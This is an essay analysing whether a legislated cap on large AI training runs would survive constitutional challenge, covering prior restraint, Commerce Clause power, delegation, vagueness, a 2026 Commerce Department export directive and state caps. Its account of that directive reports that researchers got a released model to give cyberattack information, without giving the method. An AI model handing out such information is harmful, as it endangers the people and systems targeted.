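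*Thomas v. Chicago Park District* may not clearly prevent an agency from delaying a licensing decision indefinitely. In *Granite State Outdoor Advertising v. St. Petersburg* (2003), the Eleventh Circuit read *Thomas* to mean that a content-neutral permit rule for signs needed no deadline. A developer would reply that the Supreme Court mentioned Chicago's 28-day deadline when it approved the city's rules, and that a court can't effectively review a decision the agency never makes. The second point is persuasive, because an agency with no deadline has as much discretion as the mayor had in *Lakewood v. Plain Dealer*.

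Congress could fix this with one sentence setting a deadline, and other federal schemes suggest 30 days. A company that files plans to test a new drug on people may generally begin after 30 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objects. According to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), President Trump's Executive Order 14409 gives agencies up to 30 days with a finished model before release, as part of a voluntary review. But treating the department's silence as approval, as the drug rule does, would be reckless if the department were short of staff and the training run were dangerous. A better rule would let the developer go straight to a judge when the deadline passed, and keep the run on hold until the judge decided.

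The burden of proof in *Freedman* would be much harder to meet. The government would have to prove that a model was dangerous before anyone had built it, whereas a judge could watch Freedman's film. Westover and Sheffield doubt that scientists can reliably predict whether an unbuilt model will be dangerous. If the full *Freedman* rule applied, the department would therefore lose many of the cases in which it was uncertain, which are the ones a licensing system for dangerous technology is meant to catch. Under *Thomas*, the department could instead require developers to show that they had met published safety conditions.

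None of these procedures would help a developer during the initial pause, when there would be no licence to apply for. Mark and Scher warn that, if the First Amendment protects AI, an outright moratorium would come close to the kind of prior restraint courts presume invalid. In *Arcara*, however, the Supreme Court said that an order closing a bookshop was not a prior restraint, partly because it didn't depend on any judgement about particular books. The pause likewise doesn't depend on what a model would express, so it may not be a prior restraint either. But the Court also relied on the owners' freedom to sell the same books elsewhere, and a developer under a national pause would have no equivalent freedom.

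### Licensing models and classifying research

Mark and Scher mainly distinguish licensing models from classifying research. They think a government could defend licensing but would struggle to defend classification. They call a licence an administrative prior restraint, which can survive a constitutional challenge if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review, and if the government must justify a refusal. Classifying AI research would forbid people to publish scientific findings, which they call a classic prior restraint.

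The distinction is sound, but their case for licensing is somewhat too optimistic. They say that the procedural nature of approval regulation builds in enough protection for developers, which is true only if the legislature includes the procedures. They also cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government ban training for designated terrorist groups without proof of an imminent attack. But that law applied to help given to, or coordinated with, those groups, and the Court stressed that people could still speak independently on the same subjects. A company training a model for the public isn't helping or coordinating with such a group. Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, describes the analysis as a starting point for future work.

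A legislature that capped training would have a serious reason to consider restricting papers on how to train more efficiently, because better algorithms let developers do more below a fixed compute threshold. Mark and Scher compare AI chips to fissile material and algorithmic advances to nuclear science. In 1940, physicists including Leo Szilard began to withhold papers that might have helped Germany build an atomic bomb. One paper reported a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. The physicists withheld their papers voluntarily, however, and a law would have to compel scientists who disagreed.

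### The Pentagon Papers and the hydrogen bomb

In June 1971, the *New York Times* began publishing a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War, and the government asked the courts to stop it. The Supreme Court refused by six votes to three in *New York Times v. United States*. Its brief joint opinion held only that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint, and each of the nine justices wrote separately.

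Mark and Scher read the case as allowing a restraint only if publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. They attribute this test to the Court as a whole, but the words are Justice Potter Stewart's, and only Justice Byron White joined his opinion. The test is still a good guide to how difficult such a case would be, though no majority adopted it. Several justices also thought it important that Congress had not authorised the courts to stop publication. A statute restricting AI research would remove that objection.

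The Atomic Energy Act allows the government to seek an injunction against the disclosure of Restricted Data, a category that includes information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons. The government reads the definition to include ideas that private citizens work out for themselves, even if they have never seen a secret document. People call such information "born secret".

A court tested this reading in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which the freelance writer Howard Morland had written from public sources and interviews. Judge Robert Warren of the federal court in Wisconsin doubted that the article would let anyone build a bomb at home, but he thought it might help a country get one sooner. He found that the risk met Stewart's test and issued a preliminary injunction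 in March. He reasoned that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear annihilation, a graver harm than wrongly restricting speech.

The magazine appealed, and the Seventh Circuit heard arguments in September. Three days later the *Press Connection*, a Madison newspaper, printed a letter from Charles Hansen, another amateur researcher, containing much of the same information. The government abandoned the case, and the appeals court dismissed it without ruling on the injunction. *The Progressive* then published the article. One trial judge's preliminary decision is therefore the only ruling on whether the government can stop private citizens from publishing born-secret information, and it binds no other court.

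A government could use Warren's reasoning to defend limits on AI research, since he was willing to act on a small chance of enormous harm. But when he ruled, hydrogen bombs had existed for more than 25 years and their destructive power was well known. Mark and Scher noted in 2025 that AI had not demonstrated comparable destructive power. The Hugging Face attack has since shown that AI agents can do real damage, though nobody has traced it to a published training method. A reader of a paper on efficient training would still need data, engineers and many chips, so the government would struggle to show that the harm was direct or immediate.

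### Whether scientists have a right to do research

Researchers might also challenge the limit on training itself by claiming a constitutional right to do research as well as to publish it. Mark and Scher come close to this claim when they write that the First Amendment will protect university AI research because courts protect academic freedom. But the leading academic-freedom cases protected people's opinions and teaching, and did not give professors the right to operate a particular machine. *Sweezy v. New Hampshire* (1957) concerned an investigation into a lecturer's politics, and *Keyishian v. Board of Regents* (1967) concerned loyalty rules for university staff.

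John Robertson, a law professor, made a fuller argument in the late 1970s, when scientists and the public were debating the safety of recombinant DNA. He reasoned that freedom to publish findings means little if the government can stop scientists from finding anything. He accepted that the state could restrict experimental methods because they were dangerous, but not because it feared the knowledge they might produce.

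The case law gives this argument limited support. In *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), a citizen wanted to visit Cuba to learn about conditions there, and the Supreme Court held that the right to speak did not include an unlimited right to gather information. The Court noted that barring unauthorized entry to the White House also limits what people can learn. In *Wynn v. Scott* (1978), a federal judge in Illinois rejected a fundamental right to conduct medical research. Challengers have done better by arguing that a law is too vague. In *Margaret S. v. Edwards* (1986), the Fifth Circuit struck down Louisiana's ban on experiments on aborted fetuses because doctors could not tell an experiment from a medical test.

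Robertson's distinction is still useful, but it's hard to apply to AI because the experiment and the dangerous product can be the same thing. A scientist who wants to know what abilities appear at 10²⁶ operations has to train a model at that scale, or persuade someone else to, and the cap would prevent her from finding out. Its sponsors could say they fear the model rather than the knowledge, and in most cases a court would probably believe them.

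The cost of training makes courts still less likely to recognise a general right to train. Renting enough H100 chips for a run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour, so the challenger would normally be a company. Researchers who only modify existing models have a stronger claim, but Congress could exempt their work without allowing new runs above the threshold.

### Restricting both the run and the paper

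Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill proposes no limit on publishing research. If Congress required the department's approval to publish a method for training models more efficiently, the government could no longer argue that it was regulating machines, because a scientific paper is speech and an official would have to read it to decide whether to allow it. Bernstein raised the same objection to the encryption export rules. A publication limit would need at least *Freedman*'s safeguards, and the government would probably need evidence close to what Stewart demanded.

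Congress could punish researchers after they publish instead of requiring permission beforehand. Such a law would still restrict speech because of its content, though it wouldn't be a prior restraint in the strict sense. In *Smith v. Daily Mail* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a state normally needs an interest of the highest order to punish the publication of lawfully obtained, truthful information.

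The government has more power over people who accept secrecy in return for access. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review. Funding research doesn't always give the government the same power. In *Stanford University v. Sullivan* (1991), a federal judge struck down a condition in a research contract that let officials block preliminary findings about an artificial heart. A limit on publishing would therefore be fairly safe if it covered only the department's own inspectors, but not if it covered every computer scientist in the country.

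The Atomic Energy Act shows how Congress can separate licensing from limits on publication. It requires a licence to build or operate a reactor, even for someone whose plans contain nothing secret. Congress could likewise license large training runs without restricting papers about training. If it also banned publication in the same law, a court could strike down the ban and keep the cap, but challengers would first use the ban as evidence that Congress wanted to suppress information. That would weaken the government's claim under *O'Brien* that the cap is unrelated to expression.

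A publication ban might achieve little. DeepSeek is based in China, so an American ban would not have stopped it from publishing its account of how it trained R1. A court asked to enforce the ban against an American researcher who explained the same method would face the problem that ended the *Progressive* case, because the information would already be public.

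## What Congress may cap and how much it may delegate

Congress can legislate only under the powers that the Constitution lists, so a federal cap would need to fall under one of them even if it survived every free-speech challenge. The obvious one is the power to regulate commerce among the states, which very likely covers commercial training. The Sanders–Casar bill is more open to challenge over how much it lets a secretary decide and how it words some of its crimes.

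### Home-grown cannabis and in-house models

The Supreme Court lets Congress regulate a local activity if its combined effect across the country substantially affects interstate commerce. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), an Ohio farmer had exceeded his federal wheat quota and said the extra wheat was for use on his own farm. The Court upheld the penalty because farmers who grow their own wheat buy less of it, and if enough farmers grew their own, the national price would fall.

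*Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) applied this reasoning to an outright ban. Angel Raich and Diane Monson, two patients in California, used cannabis that state law allowed and federal law prohibited. Neither woman sold any, but federal agents destroyed the six plants Monson grew for herself. The Court upheld the federal ban 6–3 because Congress could rationally conclude that home-grown cannabis, taken together, would affect the national market, and that exempting it would make the ban harder to enforce.

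A large training run is more obviously commercial than growing six plants. The developer rents or buys chips made abroad, hires engineers from across the country, and usually sells access to the finished model in every state. It doesn't matter that the bill's sponsors care about safety rather than trade. In *Heart of Atlanta Motel v. United States* (1964), the Court let Congress use the commerce power to ban racial discrimination in hotels, although the main objection to discrimination was moral.

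A challenger would rely on *United States v. Lopez* (1995), in which the Court struck down a federal ban on carrying guns near schools. The government had argued that guns in schools harm education, which eventually makes the workforce less productive. The Court rejected this argument because it would let Congress regulate almost anything, and because carrying a gun was not an economic activity. The challenger would say that a cap is likewise a ban on a dangerous object, presented as market regulation. But spending many millions of dollars to produce a model is itself an economic activity, so the government would not need to rely on such a long chain of effects.

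*NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) gives a challenger even less support. Five justices concluded that Congress could not use the commerce power to make people buy health insurance, although the Court upheld the requirement as a tax. The five justices objected to forcing people into a market they had stayed out of, and a cap does not force anyone to train a model.

A company that trained a model only for its own engineers would be in much the same position as the farmer in *Wickard*, since it would be making something it could otherwise buy. A university with no plans to sell its model would have a slightly better argument. But it would compete with companies for the same chips, and anyone who obtained a copy of the weights could use them commercially.

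The hardest case for the government is a researcher who changes a few weights in Llama 3.1 on a computer she already owns. *Raich* still favours the government, because Congress could rationally believe that an exemption for small modifications would let people remove a model's safeguards and share the result. Congress could strengthen its position by requiring proof that the chips or the weights had crossed a state line. It added a similar requirement to the school gun law after *Lopez*, and federal appeals courts have upheld the new version.

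### A threshold that changes every year

Congress may leave decisions to officials only if it gives them what the Supreme Court calls an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Court has struck down grants of power to the executive for lacking such a principle in only two cases, both in 1935.

The Supreme Court could have tightened the test for delegating power in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Federal law makes telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries. The Federal Communications Commission sets the rate every quarter, and the challengers objected that Congress had set no numerical limit on how much the commission could collect. The Court upheld the scheme 6–3. It asked whether Congress had made clear the general policy the agency must pursue and the boundaries of its authority. Congress had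 told the commission to raise what was "sufficient" for listed purposes, and the Court read that word as setting both a maximum and a minimum.

A compute threshold differs from a telephone charge because exceeding it can be a crime, so *Touby v. United States* (1991) is the better comparison. In the early 1980s, chemists were altering banned drugs slightly to make new ones that the law did not yet cover, and banning a drug ordinarily took six months to a year. So Congress let the attorney general ban a new drug temporarily if that was necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. Daniel and Lyrissa Touby, convicted of making a stimulant called Euphoria, argued that only Congress could decide what was a crime.

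The Court unanimously disagreed. It left open whether Congress must give more specific guidance when an official's decision creates a crime, because the drug law was specific enough either way. The attorney general had to consider the drug's history of abuse, how widespread the abuse was and the risk to public health, and had to publish a notice 30 days before the ban. The ban lasted a year and could be extended once, by six months. A defendant could also challenge the ban at trial.

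The secretary's yearly adjustment has a similar justification, since better training methods would let developers get around a fixed threshold much as the chemists got around the list of banned drugs. A bill that only told the secretary to "adjust" the threshold would probably survive, since courts can find a principle in a law's stated purpose. But a careful drafter would copy the drug law. The bill could direct the secretary to set the threshold where tests show a serious risk of specified harms. It could also list the evidence the secretary must consider and set upper and lower limits on the threshold.

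Lowering the threshold needs the most care. A run that was legal when it started in December could become a crime in January unless the bill exempted runs already under way. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote the dissent in *Consumers' Research* for himself and two other justices, has objected particularly to letting officials define crimes. If two more justices agreed with him, the Court could strike down the adjustment. The initial figure of 10²⁵ would be much safer, because Congress would have chosen it.

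Mark and Scher worry that the secretary could not act fast enough. An important federal rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days open for public comment, and up to 90 more days in a final review. Together, these steps could delay a new threshold by about eight months. They recommend that Congress exempt an AI agency from them. The drug law's 30-day notice is a useful compromise, because it warns developers without giving them months to train under the old limit.

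In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) quotes Amodei's view that the government should be able to block the deployment of a model if third-party assessment finds unacceptable risks. Congress would face a separate delegation problem if it gave the evaluators themselves that power. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court refused to let a majority of coal producers set binding rules for the rest. The Court accepted the private administrator of the fund in *Consumers' Research* because the commission made the decisions. An outside evaluator could therefore recommend that a training run stop, but an official would have to decide.

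### Caps under older statutes

Will Rinehart, in *Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI?* (2024), thought Congress would probably have to pass a new law to authorise a moratorium on AI training. He could find no authority for one in the president's emergency powers or in the Defense Production Act, which President Biden had used to make developers report their safety tests. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, had published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and saying that governments should impose a moratorium if developers refused. Rinehart complained that hardly anyone had asked what legal authority such a moratorium would have.

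Mark and Scher reach the same conclusion with a more detailed argument. The Defense Production Act is meant to secure supplies for the military. It lets the president prioritise defence orders, stop people hoarding scarce materials and demand information from companies. Mark and Scher think a court that read the Act generously might let the president make cloud companies serve government-approved customers first, but that would be a much weaker power than forbidding anyone to train AI models.

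Courts read old statutes especially narrowly when an agency claims a large new power. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to make a decision of vast economic or political significance. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), holding that the Clean Air Act's provision on the "best system of emission reduction" did not let the Environmental Protection Agency shift the country's electricity generation away from coal.

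The most recent test of presidential power under an old statute is *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had imposed tariffs on most imports under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president "regulate" importation in an emergency. On 20 February, the Court held by six votes to three that the Act does not authorise tariffs. The majority agreed only that, on an ordinary reading of the statute, regulating does not include taxing (Congressional Research Service, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers*). Chief Justice John Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, but only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined him. Justice Elena Kagan and two others thought the doctrine unnecessary.

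The ruling does not automatically defeat a training cap under the same Act. Tariffs failed because the Act does not mention them, but it does let the president "prohibit" transactions involving property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, to deal with a threat that comes largely from abroad. An American company training a model in Texas on its own chips would seldom meet those conditions. Rinehart also points to the Berman Amendment, which keeps the president from using these powers to block the exchange of informational materials.

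The Sanders–Casar bill largely avoids these difficulties because it expressly forbids training. The major questions doctrine could still matter if the secretary later used the law to limit something it does not clearly cover, such as the computation that finished models use to answer questions.

### The Commerce Department's directive of June 2026

The US government has already used an older statute to make a company withdraw AI models. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, available to fewer customers, was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, soon got Fable 5 to give them information about carrying out a cyberattack. According to Rozenshtein, the former White House adviser David Sacks said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused.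 Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the flaws the researchers found were minor and previously known, and that other public models could find them too.

The department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The order applied to foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone that day.

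Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence when an export might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

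Neither ground fits the order well. The regulation is about particular countries, but the order treated a Canadian customer the same as a Russian one. More importantly, using a model over the internet may not be an export. The department advised in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

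The department could point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If that lets a foreign company copy much of what a model can do, access looks more like a transfer of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* disputes this argument. People can also reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, yet the export rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

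Members of Congress also asked, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), whether the department had followed the public notice and interagency process that the 2018 Act requires before identifying an emerging technology. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the department's letter and did not need to, because private letters to companies follow a looser process than licence applications. That may be true under the regulation, but it does not obviously settle whether the department complied with the Act.

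The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June, after daily talks, Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for that model. Anthropic added safeguards against the technique Amazon's researchers had used. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

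No court is known to have ruled on the directive. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington, arguing among other claims that the directive exceeded the 2018 Act. The department lifted the controls a week later, which left little for an injunction to stop. Legion could reply that the department might impose such controls again. Kessler's testimony supports that argument, since he told the committee that his bureau still had tools to limit the release of models.

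Legion would also have trouble getting a court to review the order in the usual way, because the 2018 Act exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. Legion would be left mainly with a constitutional claim or an argument that the department acted entirely outside its powers. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court stressed that the second kind of argument rarely succeeds.

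On the merits, the tariff ruling would help a challenger. Justices who accept the major questions doctrine might see a large new power in a statute that nobody had used this way before. Those who don't could decide that answering a question over the internet is not exporting a model.

An export order is an even weaker basis for a training cap, because an American company that trains a model in the United States exports nothing. The department could make a training run harder by forbidding foreign engineers to handle the weights, as Rozenshtein notes, but it could not forbid the run itself. Still, the episode shows that an order can be effective for a while even when the legal authority for it is doubtful. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it within hours, and the government got new safeguards before any judge had considered whether the order was lawful.

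### Crimes that depend on a definition

A statute can give an agency clear authority and still be too vague to support a criminal conviction. Courts ask whether the law gives fair notice of what it forbids and whether it leaves police and prosecutors free to decide that themselves. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said that business regulation can be less precise, because companies can plan ahead and ask the regulator what a rule means, but that criminal penalties call for more precision. The Sanders–Casar bill regulates businesses, but some offenders could face 20 years in prison, so a court would probably require a high degree of precision.

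A limit of 10²⁵ operations should satisfy that court. It leaves some questions open, such as whether a developer must add up the computation from several runs that build on one another, or count the computation an older model used to generate the training data. The department could answer them in its rules, and a developer with an unusual case could ask the department before training.

The ban on superintelligence is harder to apply. A model might outperform most professionals at law, medicine, translation and programming, but be unable to run a warehouse or learn an unfamiliar board game in an afternoon. Whether it exceeds human performance "across most domains" depends on how one defines a domain and on whether the comparison is with an average adult or the best specialist. The bill's sponsors could not point to an accepted list of domains, and two honest prosecutors could look at the same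 test results and disagree about whether anyone had committed a crime.

The government's best answer comes from *Johnson v. United States*, even though the Court found a law vague in that case. The law required judges to imagine the ordinary version of a crime and estimate how dangerous it was. Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion distinguished that law from the many that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did. A jury in a superintelligence case would likewise have an actual model to examine. But the everyday experience that jurors use to judge whether a risk was substantial would help them very little in comparing a model with humanity.

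For some provisions, the bill punishes only reckless breaches, but that doesn't help much either. A reckless person knows of a serious risk and ignores it. A prosecutor could use a company's emails to show that its engineers expected an extremely powerful model, but would also have to show that they knew it might cross the legal line, and nobody can say exactly where that line is.

The Third Circuit's decision in *Defense Distributed* shows that a law can define a forbidden file by its capability without being too vague. Besides the speech claim, the court rejected a vagueness challenge to New Jersey's ban on gun-printing files. Anyone can check whether a file is illegal by seeing whether it prints a trigger. A ban on training a model that can break into a specified test network without human help would be similar, because the developer could run the same test during training. Congress could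 replace the general definition with a list of such tests and let the secretary update the list, within limits like those in *Touby*.

If Congress kept the present wording, a court might interpret it narrowly rather than strike it down, for instance by applying it only to models able to destroy or disempower humanity. Even then, a developer would have to guess whether a model that does not exist yet would have that ability.

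### Fairness and equal treatment

Developers might also claim that substantive due process protects a basic right to build new technology, but the claim would almost certainly fail. Since the late 1930s, the Supreme Court has reviewed limits on economic freedom under the rational-basis test, and Mark and Scher find no tradition of a right to innovate that might justify stricter review.

Procedure deserves more attention because the bill lets the government revoke a company's charter. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether he might have been at fault. A company that could lose its whole business would presumably be entitled to at least as much. In an emergency, the government can act first and hold the hearing afterwards. The Court allowed this in a 1908 case about Chicago's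 seizure of spoiled poultry from a cold store. The government could use that precedent to halt a dangerous training run for a few days, but could hardly use it to dissolve the company.

Equal protection adds little, because the greater danger from large models is a rational reason for a threshold that treats large developers differently from small ones. A single company could still complain if officials treated it worse than its competitors for no reason. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the Court allowed a homeowner to sue her village for demanding a 33-foot strip of her land in return for a water connection when it had asked her neighbours for 15 feet. If the department refused xAI a licence but granted one to a rival with the same safeguards, xAI could bring a similar claim, and the department would need records explaining the difference.

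## State caps and the dormant Commerce Clause

A state can pass a training cap under its general authority to protect its residents' health and safety. But because developers sell the same models across the country, the cap is open to challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, which limits state laws even where Congress has not legislated. The clause forbids discrimination against outsiders and excessive burdens on interstate commerce, and it can stop a state from controlling business that takes place wholly in other states.

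### What the pork case changed

The leading modern decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). In 2018, about 63 per cent of California voters approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in stalls too small to turn around in, or from their offspring. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. Two farming groups sued and lost by five votes to four.

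*Ross* left the rule against discrimination unchanged. Courts generally strike down a law that clearly discriminates against outsiders unless the state shows that the law is narrowly tailored to a legitimate local purpose and that no reasonable, nondiscriminatory alternative exists (Congressional Research Service, 2023). The pork producers in *Ross* conceded that Proposition 12 did not favor Californian farmers.

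A state could break this rule unintentionally if it allowed large training runs only at data centres within its borders, so that its inspectors could watch them, and banned models trained in large runs elsewhere. In *Dean Milk v. Madison* (1951), the Supreme Court struck down a Wisconsin city's ban on milk pasteurised more than five miles away. The city wanted to inspect the plants, but it could have sent inspectors further and charged the dairies for the trip. A state could likewise send its inspectors to data centres in other states.

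*Ross* did much more to narrow the rule against controlling business in other states. In *Baldwin v. G.A.F. Seelig* (1935), the Court struck down a New York law that barred dealers from selling Vermont milk unless they had paid the Vermont farmers New York's minimum price. It later struck down New York and Connecticut laws that tied the local price of spirits and beer to prices elsewhere. All nine justices in *Ross* rejected the pork producers' argument that these cases forbid almost any state law that in practice controls commerce outside the state. The majority explained that the older cases concerned states trying to take away outsiders' competitive advantages, and that nearly every state law has some effect beyond the state's borders.

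The test for excessive burdens comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a company to pack its cantaloupes in the state before shipping them, which would have required a $200,000 packing plant the company did not need. The Court held that even a law that treats everyone alike fails if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In *Ross*, the justices disagreed about whether courts can make that comparison when the benefits are moral, and about whether the producers had alleged a large enough burden.

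| Justices | Can courts weigh such costs and benefits? | Did the producers allege a substantial burden? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Dismiss the case |
| Barrett | No | Yes | Dismiss the case |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | Dismiss the case |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Send it back to the lower court |

In *National Pork Producers v. Ross*, six justices agreed with the producers that courts can weigh a state law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits, and five agreed that the producers had adequately alleged a substantial burden. Only four agreed with them on both points. The Volokh Conspiracy's *How Did Justice Gorsuch Lose A Majority In National Pork Producers?* concludes that no single opinion controls.

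Two papers from the AI industry's side misread the vote in opposite directions. The law firm Arnold & Porter wrote *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) for the American Innovators Network, an advocacy group. The memorandum treats the passage finding no substantial burden as the Court's opinion, though only four justices joined it. Perault and Ramaswamy wrote *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025) for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI companies. They say the four dissenters would have invalidated Proposition 12, but the dissenters would only have let the lawsuit continue.

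*Pike* therefore survives, and a challenger can still argue that high compliance costs count. If the justices held to their 2023 positions, the challenger would start with four votes and need one more. It could try to persuade Sotomayor or Kagan that a cap burdens commerce more than Proposition 12 does. It could also try to persuade Barrett, who thought no court could weigh California's moral objection to cruelty against money. If a state defended its cap as a way to prevent cyberattacks, she might find the benefits easier to compare with the costs. If the state said that its residents did not want to pay for reckless development, its defense would be closer to California's in *Ross*. A state could make both arguments, and it would need evidence of danger anyway to answer a free-speech challenge.

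### Three ways to write a state cap

Suppose California adopts the Sanders–Casar threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and a developer plans a run of 10²⁶ operations at a data centre in Texas. If California banned only training inside the state, the ban would not affect this developer. If it banned the sale in California of any model trained above the limit, the developer could still train the model and sell it in the other 49 states. If it applied the limit to every developer that does business in California, wherever the training takes place, the developer would have to cancel the run or stop doing business in California.

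The ban on training inside California is the safest of these in court. Arnold & Porter think states are in a relatively strong legal position when they regulate AI developed or sold within their borders, and this ban doesn't favour local companies or regulate what they do in Texas. It would also drive work out of the state, unlike Arizona's cantaloupe order, which kept work in. The ban would hurt a company with its own data centre in California more than one that rents chips, but that difference is probably not enough to make it unconstitutional. In *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), the Court upheld a law that made oil producers give up their petrol stations in Maryland, reasoning that the Commerce Clause protects the interstate market, not particular companies or their ways of doing business.

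The same ban would do the least for safety, because a model trained in Texas can attack a Californian power grid as easily as one trained in San Jose. It would also need a rule for training runs that use data centres in several states at once. Counting only the operations performed in California would let a developer do slightly fewer than 10²⁵ there and the rest in Nevada, but counting the whole run would mean that California was regulating some computation in Nevada.

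The ban on sales resembles Proposition 12 most closely. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* repeated an old principle that a state may forbid the sale of things it considers harmful if it doesn't discriminate. Gorsuch gives the example of states that ban the sale of horsemeat for human consumption, although this hurts producers elsewhere (Barnett and Blackman, eds., 2023). Even the pork producers conceded that a state may sometimes refuse goods because of how they were made, for example with child labour.

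A court applying *Pike* would consider the sales ban's costs outside California. The state has nearly 12 per cent of the US population, so a developer whose customers were spread evenly across the country would lose about that share of its American sales of the model. The pork producers had estimated that their production costs would rise by 9.2 per cent, or between $290 million and $348 million. A leading AI company could lose more. But four of the justices who upheld Proposition 12 counted withdrawal from the state among the choices that kept the burden tolerable, and losing access to the model would affect Californian buyers most.

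The benefits of the sales ban are modest too. It would keep the model from Californians who might misuse it and slightly reduce the income from large training runs. It would not stop someone in Ohio from using the model against a hospital in Fresno. A challenger would cite *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981), in which the Court struck down Iowa's limit on truck length after finding its safety benefits illusory. California would answer that the ban at least partly protects its residents and expresses their moral objection. Given how the justices voted in *Ross*, the ban would probably survive.

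The rule for every developer doing business in California is much harder to defend, because it would forbid a training run in Texas even if the developer never offered the resulting model to a Californian. In *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), the Court struck down an Illinois law that let a state official block a takeover offer nationwide. Illinois had no legitimate interest in protecting out-of-state shareholders, and the law applied even to some companies with no shareholders in Illinois. In 2015, the Ninth Circuit stopped California from making its residents pay artists a royalty when they sold paintings in other states. Arnold & Porter doubts that a state can regulate a company's AI work elsewhere just because the company employs people or does some business in the state.

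California's best answer would be that a dangerous model threatens Californians wherever a company trains it. The Supreme Court has long let a state punish people for out-of-state acts that were intended to cause harm within the state and did. But a developer in Texas doesn't intend to harm anyone, and the harm may never happen. If risk alone were enough, California could set the safety rules for Arizona's nuclear power station.

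The rule would also have trouble under *Pike*. To continue its training run in Texas, a developer would have to give up all its business in California, including sales of models well below the limit. If it kept that business instead, customers in Texas would lose a model their own state allows. Arnold & Porter list burdens that fall disproportionately on out-of-state consumers among the best remaining grounds for a *Pike* claim. A court would probably strike down this version, or at least refuse to let California apply it to training elsewhere.

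### One model for fifty states

The strongest general argument against state caps is that developers train one frontier model for all markets. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, argues in *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority* that pig farmers can build different pens for California, but training a separate frontier model for one state is a "billion dollar undertaking" with uncertain results. A training run can last for months, and developers can't afford fifty of them. Frazier concludes that one state's rules about training would determine what every American can use.

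He is right about a law that tells developers how to train. If California required every model to learn from certain data and Texas forbade the same data, no single training run could comply with both laws. He is also right about a cap on every developer that does business in California. But a developer could comply with a ban on selling large models in California by selling Californians a smaller model or none, without training a second frontier model.

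Most developers already have smaller models. If a developer needed a new one just below the limit, renting the chips at $2 an hour each would cost about a tenth of the roughly $140 million needed for the Texas run. The developer could train the smaller model on the Texas model's answers, unless California also counted the larger model's compute toward the limit. Californians would have a worse model than Texans, but California has chosen to impose that burden on its own residents.

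Pork was also harder to divide than Frazier suggests. In their question to the U.S. Supreme Court in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2022), the producers stressed that processors cut up a single pig and sell the pieces nationwide, so consumers everywhere would pay for California's rule. They also claimed that almost no farms met its standards. But farmers could still keep separate herds, and nobody can divide a training run that way.

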